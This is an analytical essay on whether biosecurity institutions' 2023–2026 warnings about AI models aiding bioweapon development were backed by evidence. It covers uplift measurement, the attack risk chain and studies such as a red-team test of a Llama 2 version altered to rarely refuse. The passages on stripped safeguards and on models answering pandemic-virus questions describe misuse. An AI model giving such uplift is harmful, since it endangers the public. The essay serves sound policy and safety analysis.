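# Did biosecurity institutions' warnings about AI outrun the evidence on misuse uplift?

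## What misuse uplift means and who gave the warnings

Misuse uplift is the extra ability that an AI system gives a person who wants to cause harm, beyond what that person could do with the resources they already have. From 2023, several trusted security and health bodies warned that language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help people make biological weapons. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), a prominent report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), described AI tools whose misuse had "the potential to cause a global biological catastrophe". Early in 2024, the American research organisation RAND and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Critics say that the institutions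 had lent their authority to a claim without evidence. Defenders answer that models have grown much stronger since, and that waiting for proof could do great harm. They are right on the first point. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, several major developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices.

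### Uplift, and why the internet is the yardstick

Suppose a hundred people who have never made a soufflé each try to bake one. Fifty may use only internet search, and the other fifty may also use a chatbot. If ten people in the first group succeed and fifteen in the second, the chatbot has raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, an uplift of ten percentage points. Someone who looked only at the second group and saw that the chatbot explains soufflés well might credit it with all fifteen successes, although about ten of those bakers would probably have succeeded with search alone.

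Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express the comparison as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing, and the soufflé example gives 1.5. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the system has made an impossible task possible. The ratio is easy to read, but it doesn't show how large the change is in absolute terms. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same U as a rise from 10% to 50%. In a small study, the comparison group may also score zero by chance, and then one success in the other group makes U infinite.

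The comparison group needs the internet because a would-be attacker has it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that much of the worrying information language models can produce is already public. A model that recites it accurately may therefore have added nothing. In a red-team study, people play attackers to find out what a system would let them do. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that reports of such studies rarely include a measure of what the same people could have done with a search engine.

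The baseline for measuring uplift also changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists ways a comparison group can get AI help by accident: search engines now have AI built in, some of the web is AI-written, and participants can ask a chatbot at home. This help shrinks the measured difference between the groups without making the model any less dangerous.

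Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usage. A group of RAND researchers count any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute focuses on harmful real-world tasks and bad actors. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses the word in a similar sense but does not define a method. OpenAI rarely uses it, and has applied it to the gain from one model version to the next. That gain is a different quantity, since a new model can far outperform its predecessor and still offer little more than a search engine does.

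Marginal risk is broader than uplift. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the additional risk society bears because of a model, relative to existing technology or another stated baseline. They were writing about open-weight models, which makers cannot withdraw because anyone can download them, but the definition fits any model. Uplift concerns people doing a task, while marginal risk also depends on how many people would attempt it, what else stands in their way and how well society defends itself. For example, a chatbot could double the success rate of soufflé bakers who own an oven but lead to few extra soufflés if most people who want to bake one have no oven.

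### Wider access and new designs

AI might add to biological risk in two different ways, and people arguing about uplift often conflate them. Sandbrink distinguished them in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), and Carter and colleagues adapted his picture for NTI a few months later.

On this account, language models mainly widen access to what experts already know. They can combine many sources, explain technical material in plain words and point out things the user did not know to ask about. More people might become able to cause harm, while the worst harm anyone could cause stays the same. Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design molecules. They mainly help people who already have skill, and the fear is that they will allow a capable group to make something worse than anything in nature.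 If both effects occurred together, more people would be able to cause this more severe harm.

Sandbrink himself called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for careful studies of how much AI adds to what is already available on the internet. Carter and colleagues were similarly cautious about design tools. The tools required expertise, and specialists told Carter's team that even on the most successful protein-design tasks, only 20 to 50% of designs worked.

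The two kinds of tool have since become harder to separate, because language models can now act as agents that operate other software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven such agents for RAND and found them capable of initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety association, anticipates agents that coordinate several tools across a whole course of laboratory work (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026). Obtaining a working design takes much more than starting up a tool, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing the agents' design abilities separately.

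### The risk chain

A biological attack takes a series of steps, which biosecurity researchers call the risk chain, and an attacker who fails at any one of them fails altogether. First, somebody must want to cause mass harm and choose biology as the means (intent). The attacker then decides what to make and how, which requires telling sound information from unsound (planning), and obtains materials, equipment and somewhere to work (acquisition). Next, the attacker makes enough of the agent, in a form that stays harmful (production), and delivers it to the victims (release). Writers divide the chain differently. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) lists seven steps and rates four of them as potentially easier with ESM3, a biological model, though it describes this rating as subjective.

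The arithmetic is simple if the steps are independent of one another. For someone who already has the intent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at the four remaining steps:

P = p(planning) × p(acquisition) × p(production) × p(release)

If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of success, P is about 6%. An AI system that made planning certain to succeed would double P to 12.5%. But if production has only a 1% chance of success, P can't exceed 1%, however much the AI helps with the other three steps. How much a large uplift in planning raises P therefore depends on the chances of success at the steps the AI doesn't help with.

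Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a model of this kind in *Who Should We Fear More* to ask who the most likely attacker would be. They assumed that there are many weak actors and few powerful ones, and that the chance of success at each step rises with an actor's power along an S-shaped curve. When an attack requires many steps, the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of required steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. The concern about novices makes sense under this model because a technology that removed steps would change who is dangerous as well as how dangerous they are.

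Real weapons programmes were less orderly than the chain suggests. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) draws on histories of the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes, in which each stage needed its own organisation and expertise, and work did not pass smoothly to the next. AI might ease some of these difficulties if it let a small group do the work of a large team. It could also affect intent. Sandbrink noted that if AI assistants make difficult laboratory work look achievable, more people may try it, and one of them may succeed.

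### Tacit knowledge

Much of the argument is about production, and specifically about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly put into written instructions. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase for it, "we can know more than we can tell". In an interview for CTC at West Point's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy said that having the recipe does not mean you can bake the soufflé, and compared laboratory work to a trade with an apprenticeship.

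Sandbrink distinguishes kinds of tacit knowledge that AI may affect differently. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and a chatbot can do little to supply it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that could be written down but haven't been. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in several fields. An AI assistant that answers questions at the lab bench might supply a fair amount of weak and communal knowledge.

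Marris and colleagues found that influential policy reports on the misuse of biology did not contain the term "tacit knowledge", and concluded that policymakers were underrating it as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They cite a lone Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. That case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed, but it doesn't show how often, or whether amateurs would do as well with living material. Written tests cannot settle the matter either, because that requires a wet lab, where people handle real biological material.

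### The institutions

NTI is a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Its biology team deals regularly with governments, industry and international bodies, and helped to establish an international initiative on biosecurity in science. Its 2023 warning drew on a workshop and interviews with more than 30 experts, though Carter and colleagues did not try to produce a consensus among them. The experts disagreed about chatbots, and some thought that language models added very little to what a search engine already offered.

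The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has the authority of a university and of public-health expertise. Its *AIxBio* page lists testimony in 2023 and 2025 and many submissions to US agencies. The Center puts two very large harms first, the return of dangerous viruses that no longer circulate and the creation of new pathogens able to start pandemics. A smaller attack by a novice is a different threat, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

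Among the newer groups, SecureBio owes its standing to technical work on the models themselves. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, for instance, describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions while still answering legitimate ones. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that advises on extreme risks. Both appear in a long list of organisations in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of how far test scores are from any estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist with some 15 years in and around biodefence.

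Defence and foreign-policy officials listen to the security think tanks. RAND is the hardest to assign to one side of the dispute, because its researchers produced one of the null results of 2024 and have also published some of the firmest warnings. For *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, RAND's AI centre and a partner organisation brought 22 specialists together in January 2026 to work on countermeasures. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) are Washington policy institutes. CNAS was working in the field before language models existed, and in 2012 it published a study of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons.

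Official commissions have a public mandate. The main one here is the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress set up to advise it. The commission issued a paper on AI and biology in January 2024. Warnings also came from outside biosecurity bodies. Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, written for a nonproliferation centre in Vienna, notes that technology leaders had for several years been telling policymakers that tools such as ChatGPT might lower the barriers to dangerous weapons.

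Critics called biosecurity warnings exaggerated before the debate about AI began. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos challenged a set of "myths" about engineering organisms, including the idea that amateur biologists would put dangerous tools within terrorists' reach. Their second paper called the concerns exaggerated and, more importantly, misplaced. It suggested that both the technology's promoters and the people managing its risks ignored knowledge that threatened their goals. That may explain why a weak claim survives, but only evidence can show that the claim is weak.

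### What a fair judgement has to settle

Whether the warnings outran the evidence depends first on what the institutions wrote and when. An institution may have good grounds for forecasting that AI could one day help a novice, but none for claiming that it already does. The answer also depends on where the claims came from, because agreement among several institutions adds little evidence if they relied on the same demonstration.

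Each kind of test has to be interpreted separately. The null results of 2024 weigh against the warnings only if the studies were large enough to detect an effect worth worrying about. Benchmarks score a model on fixed questions without human users, so they show what a model can answer. Even those scores have become harder to interpret. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult ones. Controlled trials with human participants come closer to measuring uplift, though each covers one model, one set of tasks and one kind of participant. Design tools require their own evidence, because a trial of novices using chatbots provides little evidence for or against the claim about those tools.

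Measuring uplift is only one step in estimating the risk of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for analysis of the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, rather than model scores alone. Kapoor and colleagues say an analysis of misuse risk should cover six things: the threat, existing risk, existing defences, evidence of marginal risk, the ease of new defences, and the assumptions behind the analysis. They checked seven published studies of different kinds of misuse against this list and found six incomplete, including the one on biosecurity. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed.

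The remaining question is how much evidence a government or developer should demand before acting, given that the clearest proof of this danger would be an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) pairs uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Without such a threshold, governments and developers would not know what to do even with a precise uplift figure.

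## Establish what each institution claimed, and when

A warning that AI could help someone make a biological weapon may mean that existing models already raise the risk, or that future models could. Tests of existing models can disprove the first claim, but the second is a forecast, and a null result for the models of early 2024 does little to refute it. Many institutions also wanted governments to act now, usually by requiring tests of AI models or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A few wanted limits on who may publish or use particular tools. A forecast alone may justify a test, but such limits need better grounds because they also affect everyone who uses the tools for ordinary research.

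From 2023 to 2025, the biosecurity institutions mostly warned about future AI models and asked for action. They made only cautious claims about existing models, and several conceded that those models added little uplift for misuse. The firmest claim about models already in use came in July 2026.

### NTI's report and its press release

NTI released the report by Carter and colleagues in London on 30 October 2023, the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit and the day the Biden administration issued its executive order on AI. Carter and colleagues wrote that misuse of "AI-bio capabilities", a term that covered language models, design tools and automated laboratories together, "could" cause a "global biological catastrophe".

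Their claims about language models alone were much more modest. They said a person with little knowledge of biology could use one to learn about dangerous pathogens and find information that was already public. But they wrote that "significant barriers would remain", and named funding, infrastructure, materials and tacit knowledge. They thought existing language models were unlikely to produce a harmful design that was not already in the literature.

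Carter and colleagues wrote that experts disagreed about the level of risk and about which tools posed most of it, but "broadly agree" that AI will let many more people engineer biology and is therefore likely to pose "some biosecurity risks". The weapons specialists among the interviewees said that much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies in predicting how it will behave once released, and that AI tools were far from being able to do that.

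One sentence in the summary does concern the present: progress in AI "is already lowering barriers to engineering biology". The claim is about biology in general, most of which is harmless, and a remark about "tremendous uncertainty" immediately follows it. But a hurried reader could easily mistake the sentence about barriers for a claim about weapons.

Carter and colleagues recommended an international forum on safeguards, faster rule-making and legally required screening of DNA orders. They also wanted developers to adopt existing safeguards widely, including model evaluations and access controls. They were more tentative about limiting access to design tools in particular, or to computing power and data, and asked for research because they did not know how well such limits would work.

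NTI's press release, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, left out most of this caution. It kept the warning about catastrophe, including the word "could", but omitted the remaining barriers. It described the 30-odd experts as people the authors had consulted, without mentioning that they disagreed. Nicole Wheeler, one of the authors, said in the release that information about manipulating biological systems was "now easily accessible to a wide population via large language models", but the release omitted the report's qualification that this information was public anyway. Nothing in the release is plainly false, but a journalist who read only the release would have come away with a much more alarming picture than the report supports.

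### Johns Hopkins and pandemic-scale harm

In its report on a November 2023 meeting with AI companies and officials, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) wrote that it was "still unclear" how much general-purpose models would lower the barriers to bioweapons, but that the trend was towards more risk.

The Center's first submission of 2024 to NIST, the US standards agency, is dated 2 February. Biden's order had told NIST to write guidance for testing AI systems. In *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), the Center conceded that existing language models "may not assist in bioweapons planning today", citing null results that RAND had published on 25 January and OpenAI on 31 January. It still kept its warning, arguing that the models were improving rapidly.

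Pannu and colleagues asked NIST to give pandemic risks top priority. They ranked pathogens that do not spread easily between people lower, because those pathogens would not cause uncontrollable outbreaks. They worried about trained scientists and states as well as people outside the field.

In the submission, Pannu and colleagues also wanted NIST's evaluations to determine whether an AI system gives people more access to dangerous information or capabilities than other public sources do, a test of marginal risk that critics of the warnings might well have demanded too. They proposed one restriction, that developers not release a new model that would produce certain new information about pandemic pathogens until they had changed it or added safeguards that users could not remove. The Center for Health Security sent NIST further responses in June, September and December of that year.

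On 9 April 2024 the Center, NTI, the Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University wrote to the congressional commission on biotechnology. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), they asked for mandatory evaluations and red-team studies of highly capable models before release, aimed at pandemic-level risks. This demand was firmer than the one made to NIST in February, partly because NIST writes guidance while the commission advises the legislature. The four organisations argued from their experience with risky pathogen research, which had taught them to define early which risks should trigger a review.

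The Center's one-page briefs for policymakers are blunter. A heading in the January brief (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) refers to "extraordinarily dangerous consequences", while the text below it says that AI models "could" increase the risk of accidents and misuse. By April, the Center was asking Congress for "narrowly scoped" legislation against global mass-casualty events.

Jassi Pannu, the first author of the February submission, testified to a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025, speaking for herself rather than the university. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), she made much the same forecast as before, that AI "may play an increasing role" in serious biological risks "in the coming years". But she now based it on benchmarks, including a virology test on which some language models outperformed expert virologists. She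 also listed tests on which models still fell short, including one of complex reasoning and one of computational biology. Her references include neither of the null results that she and her colleagues had cited in 2024, and no newer trial comparing people with and without AI.

She asked Congress for five measures: powers for the government's AI testing centre to define which biological models pose risks to society, money for it to track language models and agents, controls on a small set of sensitive data, biosafety rules that cover AI-designed organisms, and a law on gene synthesis. She thought that only a narrow set of biological models warranted oversight, and that if a model that could reliably design working viruses were developed, its developers might have to withhold the code or the model itself.

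### The commission that found no significant increase

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) made the clearest official statement on the other side. NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (January 2024) states that "at this time" language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. Its reasons are that the models offered nothing beyond what was on the internet and could not supply the hands-on training that laboratory work requires.

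Three details limit the statement's weight as evidence. Commission staff wrote the paper and noted that it did not necessarily represent positions the commission had adopted. They cited a magazine article and RAND's study for the finding on language models, so the paper is hardly independent confirmation of RAND's findings. They also acknowledged that few studies had measured the actual risk.

The finding did not extend to design tools. The staff sorted the risks by tool and user, listing only false confidence for amateurs with a language model, but more harmful pathogens and designs that might evade detection for experts with a design tool. NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024), a companion paper, proposed promoting innovation while "continually assessing future risk".

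The commission's final report of 8 April 2025 shifted the emphasis to data, screening and competition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, it covered the convergence of AI and biology but also considered what would happen if China took the lead in biotechnology. The National Law Review quoted the commission's aim of outrunning China and slowing it down. Among biosecurity writers, Pannu welcomed the report's proposal to store biological data centrally, with tighter security for the small part most open to misuse, and others noted that it called the existing lists of regulated pathogens "blunt and reactive". None of these passages repeats or withdraws the staff's 2024 finding.

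### From "marginal" to "on the cusp"

CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) came closer than any other statement after the null results to checking whether the warnings were true. It opens with some of the most dramatic ones, which came from politicians and company heads. Vice President Kamala Harris had spoken of AI-made bioweapons that could endanger "the very existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the Senate in July 2023 of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. CNAS concluded that AI's effects on biological risk had so far been "marginal".

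CNAS still wanted policymakers to act through better screening, regular testing of models and more research on safeguards. It would consider licences for a narrow set of design tools, but only if potentially catastrophic capabilities began to appear. It also wrote that language models "may soon" help people acquire biological agents, citing the RAND and OpenAI studies among its sources. Four months earlier, a critic had cited the same two studies as proof that experts had changed their minds. The studies can be cited both ways because a small or undetectable effect today doesn't rule out a larger one later, though it is weak evidence that a larger one is coming.

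The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025. The report found that existing tools could design toxins, though these would probably have only local effects, and that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. The finding about viruses was soon outdated. Within the year, as Pannu told Congress, researchers had used AI to design complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses do not infect people.

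The National Academies excluded chatbots and general language models from its study and said the study was not a threat assessment, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT is either harmless or dangerous. The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which new data or capabilities will trigger a closer look.

In July 2025, more than 40 specialists signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which NTI published. They warned that advances in AI are "likely to lower barriers" for malicious actors. They also said AI might make it possible to design pathogens worse than any in nature, and that this "could be feasible within the next few years" without sufficient safeguards, "although the timeline is uncertain". They did not ask for restrictions on any named tool.

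Four of the five people who wrote NTI's 2023 report signed the 2025 statement. The report said that significant barriers "would remain". The statement says that building an engineered virus is "not trivial", but that the barriers "continue to drop over time". It bases this on the general pace of progress in AI and biology, and cites no trial. It also omits the report's sentence about disagreement among experts. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins center, signed too, as did Jonas Sandbrink, whose 2023 paper NTI's report had drawn on. NTI noted that affiliations were for identification only, so the statement reflects the signatories' own views and does not commit their employers.

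CSIS went further the following month, writing in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that popular language models "could soon drastically lower the informational barriers" to biological attacks. CSIS based this mainly on a change in what the AI companies reported. In February 2025, OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

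CSIS also responded to a sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which had concluded in December 2024 that existing language models posed no immediate risk. CSIS objected that the review relied on tests by two companies from the first half of 2024, and that both had since revised their assessments. That was a fair objection to the old evidence, but CSIS then overstated the new evidence. It wrote that the companies now flagged "substantial and immediate" risks, while reporting in the same sentence that OpenAI expected its models to reach the high-risk level "in the near future". CSIS also argued, citing Pearl Harbor and 11 September, that no serious security policy can prepare only for attacks that have already happened. This argument supports preparation whether or not language models provide any uplift, so it isn't evidence that they do.

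### The statements of 2026

The Federation of American Scientists began 2026 cautiously. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Mount, 2026) summarised a June 2025 roundtable at which experts were still identifying bottlenecks in how people recognise and understand the threats. NTI's tone varied more. In March it called the moment a "critical juncture" and expected the next 18 months to be pivotal, but its next survey, that spring, found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools.

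In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel hosted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, used firmer language than the earlier warnings. Its *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* stated that "controlled uplift trials have shown" that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have a leading AI model. This claim is about existing models and contains no "could" or "may".

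The claim is also poorly documented, because the sentence has no footnote and a reader cannot tell which trials the commission meant. The commission later called for "repeatable uplift trials measured against meaningful baselines", but the footnote there cites a virology benchmark, which is not an uplift trial. The claim concerns only plans, and the commission did not estimate how much a better plan contributes to producing a weapon.

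*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report published in August, concentrates on what to do. Its chapter on prevention treats language models and design tools separately. Most of its other chapters concern detection, attribution, response and resilience, which would also be useful against a natural pandemic.

Steph Guerra, a former White House science official who had signed the 2025 statement, argued openly for acting before proof. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wanted defences in place before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". In October, Panjabi (2026), a former head of White House biosecurity, called for "clear triggers for action before a crisis" in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*. This resembles the Academies' if-then strategy, and both depend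 on somebody measuring the capabilities that would trigger action.

### Who revised, and on what grounds

The table lists the main statements in order of date.

| Date | Source | Main claim about risk | Hedge or limit | Restriction sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Carter and colleagues, for NTI | Misuse of AI-bio capabilities could cause a global catastrophe | Significant barriers remain; experts disagree | Access controls; research on limits for design tools |
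| Jan 2024 | NSCEB staff | Language models do not significantly increase the risk | "At this time"; design tools riskier | None; early safeguards |
| Feb 2024 | Pannu and colleagues, for Johns Hopkins | Future systems may make pandemic pathogens easier to create | Existing models may not help | Hold back models that yield certain new information |
| Aug 2024 | CNAS | Language models may soon help attackers | Effect so far "marginal" | Licences for a few design tools, if dangerous capabilities appear |
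| Mar 2025 | National Academies | Tools can design toxins but not whole viruses | Chatbots excluded | None; agreed triggers for assessment |
| July 2025 | AIxBio Global Forum signatories | AI is likely to lower barriers as it advances | Timeline uncertain; personal signatures | Safeguards in general |
| Aug 2025 | CSIS | Language models could soon drastically lower informational barriers | Other significant hurdles | None; tests of design tools and better DNA screening |
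| Dec 2025 | Pannu, for herself | AI may play a growing role in the coming years | Only a few biological models need oversight | Controls on a narrow set of data |
| July 2026 | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Trials have shown stronger plans with AI | None on that sentence | None; testing before deployment |

None of these bodies withdrew its warning after the null results. Johns Hopkins repeated its forecast but cited different evidence for it. The July 2025 signatories sharpened NTI's wording without citing a new measurement. CSIS made a stronger forecast than CNAS had a year earlier, and the companies' revised assessments gave it a reason to. RAND published a null result in January 2024 and a firm warning in 2025.

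The forecasts are hard to check because they are loosely dated. NTI wrote in 2023 that malicious actors could "soon" exploit some AI tools to develop new agents. CNAS also wrote "soon" in 2024, as did CSIS in 2025. Amodei's forecast of two to three years was specific enough to check, and that period ended in July 2026.

### What the headlines kept

News coverage tended to drop the word "informational" from CSIS's warning about "informational" barriers, a term that excludes materials and laboratory skill. Werner (2025), in *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach*, wrote that AI could drastically lower "the barriers to bioterrorism". CSIS shares the blame, because its own summary opens with "the falling barriers to bioterrorism".

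By September 2026 some headlines treated the matter as settled. The headline of Bettelheim and Owens (2026), *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, stated the danger as a present fact, but the summary beneath it was about not knowing how some AI systems will act. Chivers (2026), *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, summarised the warning with one Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". That is true of much of biology, and it doesn't show how much AI adds. By contrast, the headline of the National Academies' own news release, Fuller (2025), *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, put the benefits first and misuse second.

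Critics also quoted selectively. In *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, accused the experts of an "about-face" after the null results. As evidence of the earlier alarm, it quoted NTI's sentence that experts "broadly agree" but omitted the preceding one, where NTI said they disagreed about the level of risk. It cited the NSCEB staff paper as a commission report. It also quoted RAND as concluding that existing language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack. In its abstract, RAND made the weaker claim that they "did not measurably change" the risk.

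## Trace the warnings back to their sources

A policy paper usually contains no experiments and cites other people's work instead. To find out how well a claim is supported, a reader has to follow the citations until they end in a test, an argument or an opinion.

Tracing a warning starts with the exact wording of the claim, including whether it concerns existing or future models and whether it compares them with the internet. The reader then opens the cited work. If that is a review or another policy paper, the reader follows its citations in turn. If the search ends in an experiment, the reader can check whether that experiment measured what the original policy paper claims. Counting the experiments also helps, because several documents may rely on the same one.

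### The footnotes of one policy paper

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some powerful models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to release with open weights, at least at first. Biological weapons were one of its main examples. Later that year, in *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) followed all the paper's citations on biological risk. 1a3orn is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk.

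The essay requires evidence that language models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is a large part of what stops people from making biological weapons. The first requirement is slightly too strict as a test of uplift, because a model could also help by saving people time and effort on information that is already public.

Several of the citations were only background. Two described AI agents for chemistry. One of these agents used 17 tools that human experts had designed, so it was hard to tell what the language model itself contributed. Another citation was a statement from a meeting organised by the think tank Helena, and it mostly cited government documents. Seger and colleagues also cited OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the claim that the model could re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds". The only matching passage 1a3orn could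 find referred to compounds that were "publicly available online", which suggests that an attacker might not have needed GPT-4.

1a3orn thought the best evidence in the set came from Anthropic. In July 2023 the company reported that biosecurity experts working with it had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. Anthropic judged that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, though it called the effect "likely small today". Dario Amodei described the same research to the Senate that month. He said existing systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a weapon, but only "incompletely and unreliably", and he extrapolated from there to forecast a substantial risk within two to three years.

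Anthropic did not publish the data behind these statements, so outsiders could not tell what the company meant by "small", or whether the experts had spent as long with a search engine as with the models. 1a3orn accepted that the statements were "more than zero evidence", but nobody outside Anthropic could check how it got from the results to the forecast. Seger and colleagues then described the findings inconsistently, quoting "likely small today" in one passage and writing in another that the tests had identified "significant potential for biosecurity risks".

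Two academic papers remained. Sandbrink's paper presented an argument rather than an experiment. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported the only published experiment in the set that had untrained people use chatbots to see what they could learn about causing a pandemic.

Sandbrink also cited Soice's experiment for one of his four points about language models. The Helena statement cited it too, as did an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. A reader who found the same warning in all these places might have thought several teams had confirmed it.

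1a3orn concluded that the citations gave "an illusion of evidence". That is a fair description of the published experiments, but it goes too far for everything cited, because Sandbrink also drew on the history of failed weapons programmes and Anthropic had run its own tests. The essay also examined the footnotes of only one policy paper, which 1a3orn had chosen partly because people in AI policy praised it. Readers pointed out that the four people who had praised it were among its authors.

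### Two experiments without an internet-only group

Soice and colleagues described a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without graduate training in science split into three groups of three or four and asked chatbots, including GPT-4, to guide them through planning a pandemic. They could also use search engines. The chatbots named several well-known dangerous viruses and explained in general terms how scientists produce them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory training, once scientists credibly identify them.

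The researchers called the study a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and based the paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. They acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a novice to a pandemic. They also wrote that they published the results because they found them concerning enough. If researchers publish such exercises only when the results are alarming, the published results will be more alarming than those of all the exercises taken together.

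Two of the same researchers worked on a second study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, October 2023). Its 17 participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. They spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, one with its original safeguards and one altered so that it rarely refused.

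Participants had instructions to state their pretended harmful intentions openly, so that the original version could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards. It almost always refused. The altered version nearly always tried to answer, and all but one participant found it much more helpful. Nobody obtained all the necessary information, though one person came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give people the means to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the original safeguards were.

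This study compared two versions of the same model and found that the one without safeguards was more likely to answer dangerous questions. It doesn't show that either version was more useful than a search engine.

Neither study had an internet-only group, so neither could show how participants would have done without a model. Nobody in the study by Gopal and colleagues completed the task, so the measured uplift in complete success could not have been above zero even with such a group. The altered model may still have helped participants get part of the way. It may also have held them back, because they wasted considerable time on facts and references it had made up. The sample was also small, and 0 successes out of 17 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

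The missing group also limits how much the results should change anyone's mind. A result supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a group with a chatbot has a 90% chance of finding the basic facts if chatbots give a large uplift, and an 80% chance if they give none, because the facts are easy to find anyway. If the group succeeds, someone who thought a large uplift was 20% likely should raise that estimate to only about 22%.

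Those percentages are invented, but there are reasons to think much of the information was easy to find. 1a3orn came to believe, after a handful of searches, that this was true of most of the alarming material in the classroom study. Unlike a novice, though, 1a3orn already knew what to look for. Gopal and colleagues wrote that public sources contained enough information to map out several feasible routes, and they scored participants against a checklist of that information.

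### What the authors conceded and defended

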